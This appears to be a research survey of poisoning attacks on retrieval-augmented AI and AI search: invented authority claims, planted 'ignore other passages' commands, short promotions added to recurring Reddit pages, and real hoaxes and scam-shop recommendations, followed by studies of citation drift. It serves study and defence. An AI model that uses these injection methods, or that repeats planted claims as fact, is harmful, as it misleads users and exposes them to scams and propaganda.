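| GPT-4, plain | 41.1 | 16.2 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4, with authority claims | 55.4 | 40.2 | 42.9 |
| GPT-4o, plain | 17.9 | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o, with authority claims | 55.5 | 43.5 | 46.1 |

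A three-to-one majority of correct documents worked well against a plain false one, particularly for GPT-4o. It failed more than 40 percent of the time when the false document included invented endorsements, even though the model's training also favoured the correct answer. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of authority, because AuthChain builds its authority passage around the elements of the question. The rewritten documents therefore probably also answered the question more directly than the originals.

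### What models respond to when passages conflict

Earlier work suggested that models respond more to relevance than to authority. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, paired contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with real web pages that disagreed. The models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored features that human readers value, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. Chang and colleagues' results appear to contradict this, since naming an institution seemed to make a large difference. The two findings may be compatible if the rewriting also made the documents more relevant.

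Presentation helps true documents too. In another test, Chang and colleagues rewrote correct documents so that each laid out the whole chain of evidence, then tested them alongside false documents written by a language model. When three-quarters of the documents were false, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 79.7 percent with the original correct documents to 88.2 percent with the rewritten ones. GPT-3.5's rose from 60.7 to 75.7 percent. The models were evidently more likely to use a complete and direct answer, whether or not it was true. Honest publishers could benefit from this, but it does not show that a model can recognise a good source.

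The table above gives mixed evidence on whether newer models weigh source quality better. GPT-4o resisted plain false documents much better than GPT-3.5 did, but the two models did about equally badly when authority claims were added and three-quarters of the documents were correct. A model would need some way to check authority in order to weigh it correctly, and experiments of this kind generally supply passages with no reliable record of who wrote them. An attacker can easily add a sentence that credits a claim to an institution. GPT-4o may have been weighing source quality with only the attacker's description as evidence.

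Training a model to reason before answering helps against crude attacks. Song and colleagues compared a small Qwen model with a version of similar size trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. A planted command to ignore the other passages succeeded 65 percent of the time on the ordinary model and 32 percent on the reasoning model. For a PoisonedRAG text, which makes a false claim without giving commands, success fell only from 58 to 51 percent. Their own attack, a text that imitates a reasoning process, succeeded slightly more often on the reasoning model (74 percent) than on the ordinary one (72 percent).

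Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested ten models and found all of them substantially vulnerable, though Anthropic's Claude resisted markedly better than the others, especially when the attacker wanted a particular false answer. The test doesn't show why, but it suggests that how readily a model accepts a planted text depends on choices its developer made.

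### Rerankers and crowded collections

Many of the high success rates come from systems with a single retrieval step. A reranker adds a second check, usually by processing the question and a passage together. This takes more computation than comparing vectors but better tests whether the passage answers the question. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that reranking makes earlier attacks much less effective. It also describes a new attack that makes very small changes to a readable text to get it past the reranker, and this attack could remain dangerous with only one planted document.

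How much a reranker helps depends on the attack. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) describes planted texts that an algorithm adjusts to match a query and that are designed to keep their meaning. Without a reranker, such a text appeared in the top ten results for 84.6 percent of searches. A small reranker lowered that to 73.2 percent and cut attack success by about 11 points. Larger rerankers lowered the retrieval rate to between 68 and 69 percent. These reductions are useful, but most planted texts still reached the top ten. A reranker is built to judge only relevance, and a false passage is relevant if it answers the question clearly.

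Splitting documents into passages creates another obstacle. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured how much of a planted document's match with the question survives the split:

retention = max_c s(q, c) / s(q, p)

Here, s is the similarity score, p is the whole planted document, and c ranges over the pieces into which the system cuts it. With the smallest pieces Nie and colleagues tested, median retention for three earlier attacks was between 0.30 and 0.34. They estimate that a piece needs about 0.70 to get past a reranker reliably. Their own attack, which writes each piece to make sense alone, kept 0.81. Retention measures similarity, not the final answer, so a low value doesn't by itself prove that an attack fails. Splitting should also matter less for very short texts, such as the false claims in PoisonedRAG, which were about 30 words long and would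 normally fit in one passage.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues' benchmark provides the broadest evidence that an attack's success depends on the set-up. They ran 13 attacks against GPT-4o-mini on five question sets and on ten enlarged versions with more texts containing the correct answers. On the original Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG succeeded 62 percent of the time and the two versions of CorruptRAG 89 and 88 percent. On the largest version, the rates were 3, 0 and 20 percent. The retrieval scores imply that the researchers planted five texts per question, so even five often failed in a collection with plenty of correct material. But the more general version of CorruptRAG still succeeded 44 percent of the time on the largest version of MS MARCO.

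Added correct texts can protect a system by pushing planted texts out of the top-k or by outweighing those that remain. The benchmark shows signs of both effects. On the largest Natural Questions collection, the simpler CorruptRAG text almost never reached the model, which is an example of the first. When the researchers retrieved more passages from the medium-sized collection, more planted texts reached the model. Most attacks became no more successful, so correct passages must have outweighed them, but both versions of CorruptRAG succeeded more often. For a text that can contain arguments against competing passages, being pushed out of the top-k seems to have been a more important barrier than being outweighed.

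Results also vary a lot between studies of the same attack. The simpler version of CorruptRAG succeeded 84 to 98 percent of the time in the original experiments. When Lu and colleagues reran it on smaller models with a different retriever and their reduced collections, it succeeded 28 to 58 percent of the time. Nobody has separated the effects of those differences. An attack success rate therefore describes a particular combination of text, collection, retriever and model, and quoting one as a measure of RAG's vulnerability in general is risky.

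### What the tests leave open about current products

The high success rates in these experiments are most informative about subjects that few documents cover. A question about an obscure product, a small company or last week's event may have only one or two correct pages, which is closer to the original Natural Questions. The same may be true of a company's internal documents, since a firm might have only one current document on its travel policy. A popular question on the web may have hundreds of correct pages competing for the top places, as in the enlarged collections where most attacks became far less successful.

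The studies also assume that the attacker knows the question. The exact wording seems to matter little, since AuthChain's success rate never fell by more than 6 points when Chang and colleagues rephrased the questions. Context matters more, since the success rates were lower after several rounds of conversation. The experiments mostly cover questions with one short correct answer, so they don't show how a planted text would affect a long comparison of mortgages or a summary of a political dispute. An attacker might find it easier to change an answer on which honest sources already disagree, or harder to control a long answer that draws on many pages.

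The choice of models also limits the evidence. The newest models attacked in the single-text studies, Qwen3 and GLM-4.5, date from 2025, and several results rest on GPT-3.5 or on models small enough to run on one graphics card. Claude's results in the benchmark make it plausible that today's leading models are much better at noticing a suspicious passage. But GPT-4o was little better than GPT-3.5 at resisting false claims of authority, so it isn't safe to assume that more capable models are protected.

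Products also do more than retrieve five passages once. An early test by Zou and colleagues used an agent that could search repeatedly before answering. Five planted texts per question produced the false answer in 52 to 72 percent of cases, compared with 91 to 99 percent in the basic system. The researchers had already added the false texts to the fixed collection that the agent searched. On the open web, an attacker must first get a text onto a page that a search engine will rank.

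## One editable page on the open web

Instead of getting a new page to rank, an attacker can add text to one that already does. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech tested how much this could change the reports of deep-research agents, which break a question into many searches. They used 176 questions on 11 topics, such as how to cancel Xfinity internet service, which cryptocurrency to buy and where to have brunch in Detroit. Each topic started with one to three questions, and a language model reworded each question ten times so the researchers could see whether different wordings led to the same pages.

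The topics don't represent everyday searching. The researchers drew them at random from a list of 199, but they had chosen those 199 because searches on them would probably return user-generated content and because manipulation could do harm.

The researchers tested three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, because they could intercept what these agents retrieved. All three got their search results from Google and wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The agents searched the live web, and the researchers' software changed the results only if they included a page the researchers had chosen. It added a short promotion for an invented product or business to the end of that page's text before the agent received it. This let the researchers measure the effect of a false comment without publishing one.

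### Different questions, the same pages

The attack depends on what Zhang and colleagues call recurrence, which in plain notation is

recurrence of page u = (questions on the topic for which the agent retrieves u) / (all questions on the topic)

A page with a recurrence of 1 comes up however the user words the question. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions about whether a Roomba or a Dyson vacuum cleaner is better.

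User-generated content made up 17 to 23 percent of the pages the three agents retrieved. Reddit supplied between 54 and 71 percent of that share, and YouTube and Facebook supplied most of the rest. Wikipedia and four other platforms together supplied only 6 to 9 percent, although the study often mentions Wikipedia as a target. On YouTube, the agents read only the text around a video, such as its title, description and any comments they could get, so a stranger could reach them only through the comments. Reddit threads are therefore the main place where an attacker could plant text.

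STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink retrieved 163, 54 and 40 user-generated pages, respectively, for at least two questions on the same topic. Two is a low threshold, since the Xfinity topic had 33 questions. Stronger evidence is that each agent retrieved at least one page for 11 or more questions. STORM and Co-STORM also had 37 recurring pages in common, so a single edit to one of those pages could reach users of both.

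The number of recurring user-generated pages varied widely by topic. STORM found 48 about cancelling Xfinity but only one about weight-loss supplements, where the researchers suspect that health authorities' websites dominate the results.

### Thirteen added words

For the main test, Zhang and colleagues picked the user-generated page that each agent had retrieved most often on each topic. They added about 13 words to its search snippet, which typically had about 25 words of its own. In other tests, they altered three pages per topic, adding either a sentence to the snippets or about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads. The table gives percentages. Exposed reports are those from runs in which the added text reached the agent.

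| Agent and altered text | Runs in which the text reached the agent | Exposed reports that name the invented entity | All reports that name it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM, one snippet | 60.6 | 50.6 | 30.7 |
| Co-STORM, three snippets | 66.1 | 61.9 | 40.9 |
| Co-STORM, three full threads | 35.7 | 52.5 | 18.8 |
| STORM, one snippet | 76.2 | 48.6 | 37.1 |
| STORM, three snippets | 87.5 | 52.4 | 45.8 |
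| STORM, three full threads | 75.6 | 40.6 | 30.7 |
| OmniThink, one snippet | 57.4 | 37.8 | 21.7 |
| OmniThink, three snippets | 78.7 | 41.7 | 32.8 |
| OmniThink, three full threads | 61.7 | 29.7 | 18.3 |

The first two columns are exposure and uptake, and the third is their product. For Co-STORM with one altered snippet, 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307. No report named an invented entity unless the added text had reached the agent, so the baseline is zero and the added text raised Co-STORM's rate of naming the entity by the full 30.7 percentage points.

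With one snippet, 38 to 51 percent of exposed reports named the invented entity. The study's abstract misdescribes these figures as the share of generated reports that cite the attacker's content. Among exposed reports, 60 to 100 percent cited the altered page, but many of these used other material from it and left the invented name out. Across all runs, 22 to 37 percent of reports contained the name, which is lower than the abstract suggests but still a lot for one sentence on one page.

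The agents' designs explain some of the differences between them. Co-STORM stores every snippet it receives as evidence, and it cited the altered page in every exposed report. OmniThink cuts texts into pieces and keeps the three that best match each section of the report, which often left the added sentence out. More exposure didn't always lead to more influence. When the researchers altered results from an entire section of a site, such as one subreddit, the text reached OmniThink in 86 percent of runs, but only 20 percent of reports named the entity.

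Results also varied by subject. When the text reached STORM, the agent always named an invented alternative to AAA, the US roadside-assistance club, but never an invented cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar towing firm fits easily into a discussion of local services, while models treat an unfamiliar coin as suspect. This is plausible, but there were only 11 questions about AAA and 22 about cryptocurrency.

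### Full threads and supplement questions

Snippets favour an attacker because they contain so little other text. The three agents normally see only snippets from Reddit, which blocks their simple requests for whole pages. To test what would happen if an agent could read whole threads, Zhang and colleagues took them from a Reddit archive. A typical thread had about 1,000 words, and the added text made up 0.5 to 3.9 percent of everything the agent retrieved.

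The full-thread test altered three pages, so three altered snippets are a fairer comparison than the single one the researchers used when they concluded that uptake held up well. In that comparison, uptake fell by 9 to 12 points in all three agents. Longer pages diluted the planted text, but much less than its tiny share of the words would suggest. Co-STORM's overall rate fell further, from 41 to 19 percent, mostly because the altered pages reached it less often.

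After a draft of the study became public, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements acknowledged that people were already attempting this kind of manipulation. The OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026) describes companies and marketing agencies flooding the r/biohackers community with promotional and fake posts. In a further experiment prompted by such real-world manipulation, Zhang and colleagues collected 460 questions from posts in Reddit's supplement communities, mainly about compounds with little good evidence behind them, and added a sentence about a nonexistent compound to Reddit snippets that Co-STORM retrieved.

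The sentence reached Co-STORM for 99 of the 460 questions (21.5 percent exposure), and 46 of those 99 reports named the compound (46.5 percent uptake), or 10 percent of all 460. Uptake was close to the 50.6 percent in the main test, but exposure was only about a third as high, probably because the supplement questions were more varied and led to a wider range of pages. The comparison suggests that an attacker gains most where many people ask nearly the same thing.

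The researchers describe the 10 percent as recommendations, but they counted any report that named the compound. In their published example, the compound appears as one that some dissatisfied users had switched to. That could still lead a reader to look for it, but it is weaker than telling the reader to take it.

### What the Cornell tests leave uncertain

GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, wrote every report in these experiments. A leading model of late 2026 may be much better at questioning an endorsement of a product that no other page mentions. The exposure figures depend mainly on the search engine and the queries, and less on the writing model.

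These rates may still be too high because Zhang and colleagues chose their target pages from the agents' own search records, which an outsider attacking a commercial product wouldn't have. The snippet test also assumes that Google's short extract from the page would include the new comment, which it might well not. The full-thread test doesn't make this assumption, so its lower rates are probably a better guide to agents that read whole pages. Moderators could also delete a comment before an agent retrieved it, and the study didn't measure how long such comments stay up.

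The researchers always put the added text last, which worked against the attack because an agent that shortens long pages is most likely to cut the end. A comment that rose up the thread by attracting votes could succeed more often.

Zhang and colleagues put the same 176 questions to Google's and OpenAI's commercial deep-research products, but they could study only the citations, because altering what the products retrieved would have meant publishing false text. User-generated pages made up 12.1 percent of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, which cited one YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity in answers to 19 questions. For OpenAI Deep Research, the figure was 0.4 percent (three of 748 citations). OpenAI's system may avoid such pages or read them without citing them. Gemini clearly uses editable pages, but its citations can't be used to infer how often it would adopt a planted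 claim. The simple filters the researchers tried on the open agents did not reliably catch the added text.

### False answers in real products

Several public cases show commercial products repeating false claims from the live web, though none was a controlled experiment. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain described the best known case to Scientific American. He published an article on his low-traffic personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited an invented contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were presenting the ranking as fact. Anthropic's Claude did not do so, according to The Donut's *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots* (2026).

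A single page was enough to start this false answer, but other pages may have helped it persist. The Donut reported on February 24, 2026 that the trick still worked on Google's AI Overviews, even after the BBC had revealed it. Germain's BBC article had repeated the ranking to debunk it, and a few blog posts had mentioned it too. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the title with an article of her own about a supposed later contest in Paris. The AI product she was trying to fool still named Germain as champion. Germain attributes this mainly to the extra coverage. If he is right, one page could establish a false answer when it had no competing pages, but one more page couldn't overturn that answer once several others had repeated it.

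Germain also invented a ranking of traffic police officers by their skill with Hula-Hoops. When the Scientific American host searched for the subject during the interview, the AI Overview described two of the imaginary officers. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reported that Google has since changed its spam policy to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, which Google calls a clarification of existing rules. The policy gives Google grounds to act against a page it has identified as spam, but it doesn't limit the page's effect on AI answers before then.

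In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short answers above the company's search results, stated that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, traced the story to r/poisonai, a Reddit community that tries to feed false information to AI models. The community started in January and had 46,000 followers by August, according to Gray (2026), in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*. Antipov (2026), in *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством*, reported that fake posts, screenshots and an imitation news site helped the story pass as credible.

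The answer cited only a false article from a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report, according to the AI Incident Database's *Search engines*. The other posts could have helped the article rank or made its claim seem better supported, so the citations don't show that the article would have worked alone. Testing that would require removing the other posts. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the tool, and it fixed the result. The false answer was circulating by June 25, but it is unclear when it first appeared or how quickly DuckDuckGo fixed it. The models that Dellinger lists for DuckDuckGo's AI products include small ones such as GPT-5.4 nano, so the episode is weak evidence about the most capable models.

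Most people who plant false text want money. Germain told Scientific American about a study of searches for the best product of some kind. In about 44 percent of cases, ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post that ranked the company first. He also found that answers about a medical product drew on a fake study the seller had put online. In these cases, the source's publisher had an obvious interest in the answer.

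Scam shops are a more harmful version of the same problem. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports on tests by the company Podqi, which asked three chatbots where to buy 151 brands and whether the brands had regional websites. Perplexity showed risky sites in 15 percent of its answers, ChatGPT in 8 percent and Gemini in 4 percent. Some of the sites impersonated working retailers, some revived the names of defunct ones, and some sold knock-offs. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57 percent recommended it as a place to shop, 34 percent listed it without comment and 9 percent warned the shopper away.

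A scam shop can be a single source, since one website can supply both the false claim and the checkout page. Podqi's figures don't indicate how many of the shops had help from fake reviews or linked sites. They also cover only answers at the time of the test, not how long a chatbot kept recommending a particular shop. Small brands fared worst, and questions about regional websites were especially likely to produce a risky link. A small brand may have no regional site, in which case the only page claiming to be one is false.

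Requests for a company's support number have a similar weakness, because the caller expects to hand over account details. In the Cornell study's Xfinity topic, which included such requests, Zhang and colleagues promoted an invented cancellation service called CancelEase, and between 41 and 62 percent of exposed reports named it. They didn't plant a false phone number, so the result shows only that agents will name an unknown intermediary to someone who wants to reach a company.

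### Data voids

A data void is a question that few pages, or few trustworthy pages, answer. Suppose a system retrieves ten pages. If 200 honest pages answer the question, a false page has to outrank at least 191 of them to be among the ten. If only three honest pages exist, the system can retrieve the false page even if it ranks last, and fewer pages will contradict it.

The hot-dog ranking had almost no competition from other pages. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* noted that Google's record of search interest in the subject was a flat line. A false story about a famous person can also face little competition. Millions of pages mention Donald Trump, but before the hoax hardly any could have discussed whether he had died of rabies, because news organisations don't usually report that something absurd hasn't happened.

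By contrast, many pages discuss the Cornell topics, such as Mexican restaurants in Austin or how to cancel Xfinity, and the attack worked because agents kept returning to the same few pages. An operator would therefore miss this attack by adding caution only for obscure questions, and would have missed Germain's website by watching only popular Reddit threads.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

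Researchers disagree about how far data voids explain chatbots' use of Russian propaganda from Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites also known as Portal Kombat. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or almost 10,000 a day, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites look independent of one another, but they only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers.

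In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, accused the Pravda network of "deliberately infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots, as quoted in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on 15 false stories that the network had spread, The Decoder reported. The chatbots repeated the false claims about a third of the time. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, had warned a month earlier that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at individual readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Observers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

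The best evidence for deliberate seeding is that the network publishes so much for so few readers. The Decoder cited an estimate that one Pravda site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Publishing on this scale makes little sense as a way to persuade human readers directly, but it could have purposes other than seeding, such as raising other sites in search results or impressing whoever pays for it.

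By contrast, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little evidence of grooming when they put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5 percent of the responses repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, according to a University of Technology Sydney summary (UTS, 2025). Alyukov and colleagues argued that these references reflect gaps in the available information. On this view, a chatbot cites a Pravda page when reputable outlets haven't covered the claim, so there is little else to retrieve.

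The two teams used different prompts, chatbots and dates, so the gap between 33 and 5 percent doesn't show that either figure is wrong. An Al Jazeera opinion article, *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, objected that NewsGuard kept its prompts private, designed two-thirds of them to elicit falsehoods or present them as facts, and counted some cautious answers as disinformation. Leading prompts can be useful for finding weaknesses, but they overstate how often ordinary users would encounter the claims. The rival study used only 13 prompts, so it could easily have missed narrow subjects on which the network has more influence.

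More recent evidence favours the chatbots. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) describes a test that used false narratives about current events, and NPR judged that the chatbots had done surprisingly well overall. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled in June. That question assumed the falsehood was true, so gentle wording can't fully explain the good results. But a prominent attack on a monastery attracts news coverage and fact-checks, so chatbots could do well on it and still fail on a claim that no reputable outlet has examined.

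The two explanations are compatible, because deliberate seeding by the network's operators is likely to work in a data void. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may deliberately target data voids. According to Lawfare, a false story can also reach chatbots without any plan to influence AI, by spreading through so many fringe outlets that chatbots pick it up from ordinary search results. The present evidence supports data voids as an explanation of where Russian claims get through, but it can't rule out that someone placed the claims there for chatbots to find.

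The two explanations suggest different remedies. If voids are the main problem, reputable outlets could publish more on neglected claims, or chatbots could decline to answer when they find only weak sources. If the network is seeding claims deliberately, its operators can move on to new gaps, and search companies would have more reason to block the sites as a group. Blocking them from search results would not remove any claims that models had already learned from them in training.

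NewsGuard and Alyukov and colleagues both counted what chatbots repeated or cited, but neither measured how much the network changed the chatbots' answers. To measure that, a researcher would have to hide all 150 or so of the network's sites from a chatbot's search results at once and ask the same questions again.

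## How much deployed answers change, and why

Outsiders can rarely stop a commercial chatbot from using a group of websites, but they can ask it the same question on different days and compare the answers. The comparison is hard to interpret because ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity often give different answers within minutes, even when nobody has edited a page.

An answer can change for four reasons. The system may make different random choices when it writes its search queries and its answer. Someone may have published, edited or deleted a page. The search system may rank the same pages differently. Or the company may have replaced the language model.

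Different study designs separate these causes. Asking a question many times within a few minutes isolates random variation, because pages, rankings and models seldom change that fast. Comparing saved copies of each cited page with later copies shows which pages changed. A researcher can detect a change in ranking by running the same search queries on two dates and comparing the order of the pages whose text stayed the same. A researcher can isolate the effect of a new model by giving the old and new models the same questions and saved passages, several times each. A study that only repeats its questions after a week or two months measures all four causes together, so it needs immediate reruns for comparison.

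### Reruns within minutes

Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, put 200 questions to the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026. Each question called for a list, such as five robot vacuum cleaners for a flat with pets. They sent every question to each system 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the US, which produced 60,000 responses. A set of 50 typically took three to seven minutes.

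Two answers to the same question had different first items 32 percent of the time, and the first item changed at least once in 74 percent of the sets of answers. Often only the order had changed: when the first items differed, each list contained the other's first item in 41 percent of cases. The time between two runs did not affect how similar their answers were, as expected if the variation was random.

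Differences between questions accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in stability, while topic, system and country together accounted for less than 5 percent. Questions with objective answers got more stable responses than questions of taste. The 32 percent is therefore an average for this set of questions, and another set could give a very different figure. When two items were nearly tied for first place, eight runs identified the more frequent one only about half the time, and 25 runs only 60 percent.

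Citations vary even more. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) queried ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google AI Mode (Google's chatbot-style search) from Switzerland. They asked 32 German-language questions about phone plans, laptops, running shoes and selling a house, repeated each up to ten times, and compared only answers at most 24 hours apart. The average Jaccard overlap of the cited sources was between 0.32 and 0.43, depending on the subject.

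A Jaccard overlap of 0.35 doesn't mean that 65 percent of an answer's sources are new, although Schulte and colleagues interpret it that way. If two lists are equally long, the share of one list that also appears in the other is

share in common = 2J / (1 + J)

where J is the Jaccard overlap. For 0.35 the share is 52 percent, so about half of the sources change. The range of 0.32 to 0.43 corresponds to between 48 and 60 percent in common.

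The researchers also asked the questions once a day for about 45 days. The overlap from one day to the next was 0.34 to 0.42, no lower than within a day, and they concluded that random variation causes most of the daily change. This is probably right, but the two datasets aren't fully comparable. The rerun figures exclude answers without citations, while the daily figures count a pair as having no overlap if only one answer had citations. The brands mentioned also overlapped more from day to day than within a day. The passage of time can't make answers more alike, so the two datasets must have differed in some other way.

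Ordinary search results vary too, but less. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) sent 100 queries to Google twice at the same moment. The overlap was 0.78 for pages in ordinary results and 0.66 for pages cited in AI Overviews. Switching from a phone to a desktop computer lowered the overlap for AI Overviews to 0.55, whereas switching from New Jersey to Texas hardly affected it. Researchers who changed devices between two dates could therefore mistake the effect of the device for a change over time.

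Edits to web pages can't explain much of this short-term variation. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) sent 200 questions about running gear to three systems every ten minutes for about four hours. For each cited page that could be downloaded, Sielinski stored a checksum, a short code that changes whenever the text does. The pages were largely stable, but the share of Gemini's citations to the Runner's World website ranged from 5.3 to 7.7 percent.

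In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) asked five AI search systems yes-or-no questions and repeated them five minutes later. Depending on the system, the verdict changed between yes, no and mixed for 9 to 27 percent of the questions. For example, an AI Overview first said that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre and then said that it does. Where possible, the researchers had set to zero the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, so some of the variation must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from the search results. Verdicts changed least often for a version of GPT-4o that seldom searched the web and most often for Perplexity's Sonar, which always searched.

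### Changes over weeks and months

Sielinski found that answers from the first and last days of a study were less similar than answers from neighbouring days, whereas random variation alone would have made them about equally similar. For questions about bird feeders, the ranking of the websites that Gemini cited had an average correlation of 0.87 from one day to the next, but only 0.69 between the first day and the ninth. The set of sources had shifted too gradually for any single day's change to reveal it.

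Chen and Koudas provide the best evidence on longer periods. They asked their 651 questions about US home internet every day from June 24 to September 21, 2026, split the 90 days into six windows of 14 days, and counted each page's citations in each window. They then compared pages of the same website. Within a window, 63 to 67 percent of the variation in citation counts was repeatable and the rest was chance. The share that two windows had in common was lower the further apart they were:

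| System | Two weeks later | Ten weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 14% |
| Gemini | 47% | 29% |
| Perplexity | 22% | 0% |

The figure for a single window already accounts for chance variation, so the decline from that level measures real change. After ten weeks, about a fifth of ChatGPT's repeatable pattern and a little under half of Gemini's remained. Perplexity's figures are less reliable because it cited nothing in 96 percent of its answers.

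A new model is an unlikely explanation, since Chen and Koudas requested each model by name through the companies' APIs. But the search results had changed. When they replayed the questions after the 90 days, the pages that ChatGPT's model retrieved explained 42 percent of the variation in its citations from the last days of the study, but only 14 percent from the first two weeks. The replay can't show whether the results changed because of new pages, edited pages or a different ranking of the old ones.

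Individual answers varied much more than these totals suggest. Two runs of ChatGPT's model on the same day had a Jaccard overlap of 15 percent in the pages they cited and 2.7 percent in the search queries they wrote. Yet across the three systems, a page's citation count on odd days had a correlation of 0.82 with its count on even days. The systems seem to draw on a slowly changing pool of pages, while each answer cites only a few of them.

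Kirsten and colleagues ran their queries in July and August 2025 and again about two months later. The links in AI Overviews had a Jaccard overlap (links in both runs divided by links in either) of 0.18, compared with 0.45 for ordinary Google results. The topics that the answers covered stayed largely the same. The researchers did not rerun these queries immediately for comparison, but later reruns by Grossman and colleagues give a rough baseline, with an overlap of 0.66 for AI Overviews generated at the same moment. The drop to 0.18 after two months is much larger than random variation would explain.

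The most alarming figures come from SISTRIX's *AI Citation drift*, which covers 82,619 prompts in six countries over 17 weeks from December 2025 to April 2026. On average, 56 percent of the websites Google AI Mode cited in a given week had not appeared in its answer the week before. For ChatGPT, the figure was 74 percent in Germany, 60 percent in the UK and 42 percent in France. SISTRIX sells search-marketing tools, including one that tracks AI citations, so it benefits if customers believe citations need constant monitoring.

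SISTRIX took one snapshot a week, so its figures combine random variation with lasting change. The table puts the studies on a common scale, using the formula above to convert Jaccard overlaps.

| System | Time between answers | Share of sources in common | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Google search | None | 88% | Grossman and colleagues |
| Ordinary Google search | Two months | 62% | Kirsten and colleagues |
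| Google AI Overviews | None | 80% | Grossman and colleagues |
| Google AI Overviews | Two months | 31% | Kirsten and colleagues |
| Google AI Mode | Up to 24 hours | 48% | Schulte and colleagues |
| Google AI Mode | One week | 44% | SISTRIX |
| ChatGPT | Up to 24 hours | 38% | Schulte and colleagues |
| ChatGPT (Germany) | One week | 26% | SISTRIX |

Two AI Mode answers shared 48 percent of their sources when given within a day of each other and 44 percent when given a week apart. Most of the weekly change that SISTRIX reports for AI Mode could therefore be random variation. The comparison is rough because the studies used different questions. In France, ChatGPT kept 58 percent of its websites from one week to the next, more than it kept within a day in the Swiss study.

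SISTRIX also points out that the weekly rate showed no sign of levelling off. Random variation would produce a steady rate too, so this doesn't show that changes accumulate. Testing that would require comparing answers many weeks apart with answers from neighbouring weeks, as Chen and Koudas did. A more useful finding is that 86 percent of AI Mode prompts had a core of one to five websites that kept appearing for weeks or months, while 89 percent of the other websites changed each week.

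SISTRIX's results for AI Overviews are hard to reconcile with the academic studies. For 53 percent of prompts, the overview cited the same websites in all 17 weeks. Counting websites instead of pages hides some changes, and the prompts include narrow product searches, such as for a particular type of car battery. These differences may not fully explain the gap.

### Sudden changes across a whole product

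A new model could change many answers overnight, but the public evidence for such shifts is indirect. seoClarity, which sells search-marketing software, tracked ChatGPT's citations in five countries and found sudden drops on March 8 and April 19, 2026. In the US, the share of answers with no citation rose from 28 to 48 percent in March. In April, the number of citations fell by more than 80 percent in the US, the UK and Germany. Citations rose back towards their earlier level in May.

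Website owners don't all edit their pages on the same day, so seoClarity reasonably infers that OpenAI changed something. But it doesn't connect either date to a model release. OpenAI could have changed how often ChatGPT searches the web or how it displays links. The pattern also differed between countries. In March, answers without citations became less common in Germany, and in April they became less common in Italy but more common elsewhere. The data cover only the number of citations, so they don't show whether the content of the answers changed.

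### Whether different sources explain different answers

If different search results cause different answers, then answers that share more sources should be more alike. Two of the studies seem to conflict on this. Grossman and colleagues found a correlation between source similarity and text similarity of 0.62 in AI Overviews and 0.55 in Gemini. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found correlations of only 0.11 for ChatGPT, 0.06 for Gemini and 0.10 for Perplexity. Source similarity therefore accounts for 38 percent of the variation in text similarity (the correlation squared) in AI Overviews, but about 1 percent or less in the second study.

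Grossman and colleagues made small edits to 200 queries, such as changing "what is" to "what's" or adding a question mark. For each query, they measured how similar the two lists of sources were and how many words the two answers shared, then correlated the two measures across all the queries. Differences between questions can produce such a correlation. Suppose the two answers to a question about a capital city share 90 percent of their sources and 90 percent of their words, while the two answers to a question about weekend trips share 30 percent of each. The correlation across these two questions is perfect, but the reason could be that the first question has a single answer and the second has hundreds.

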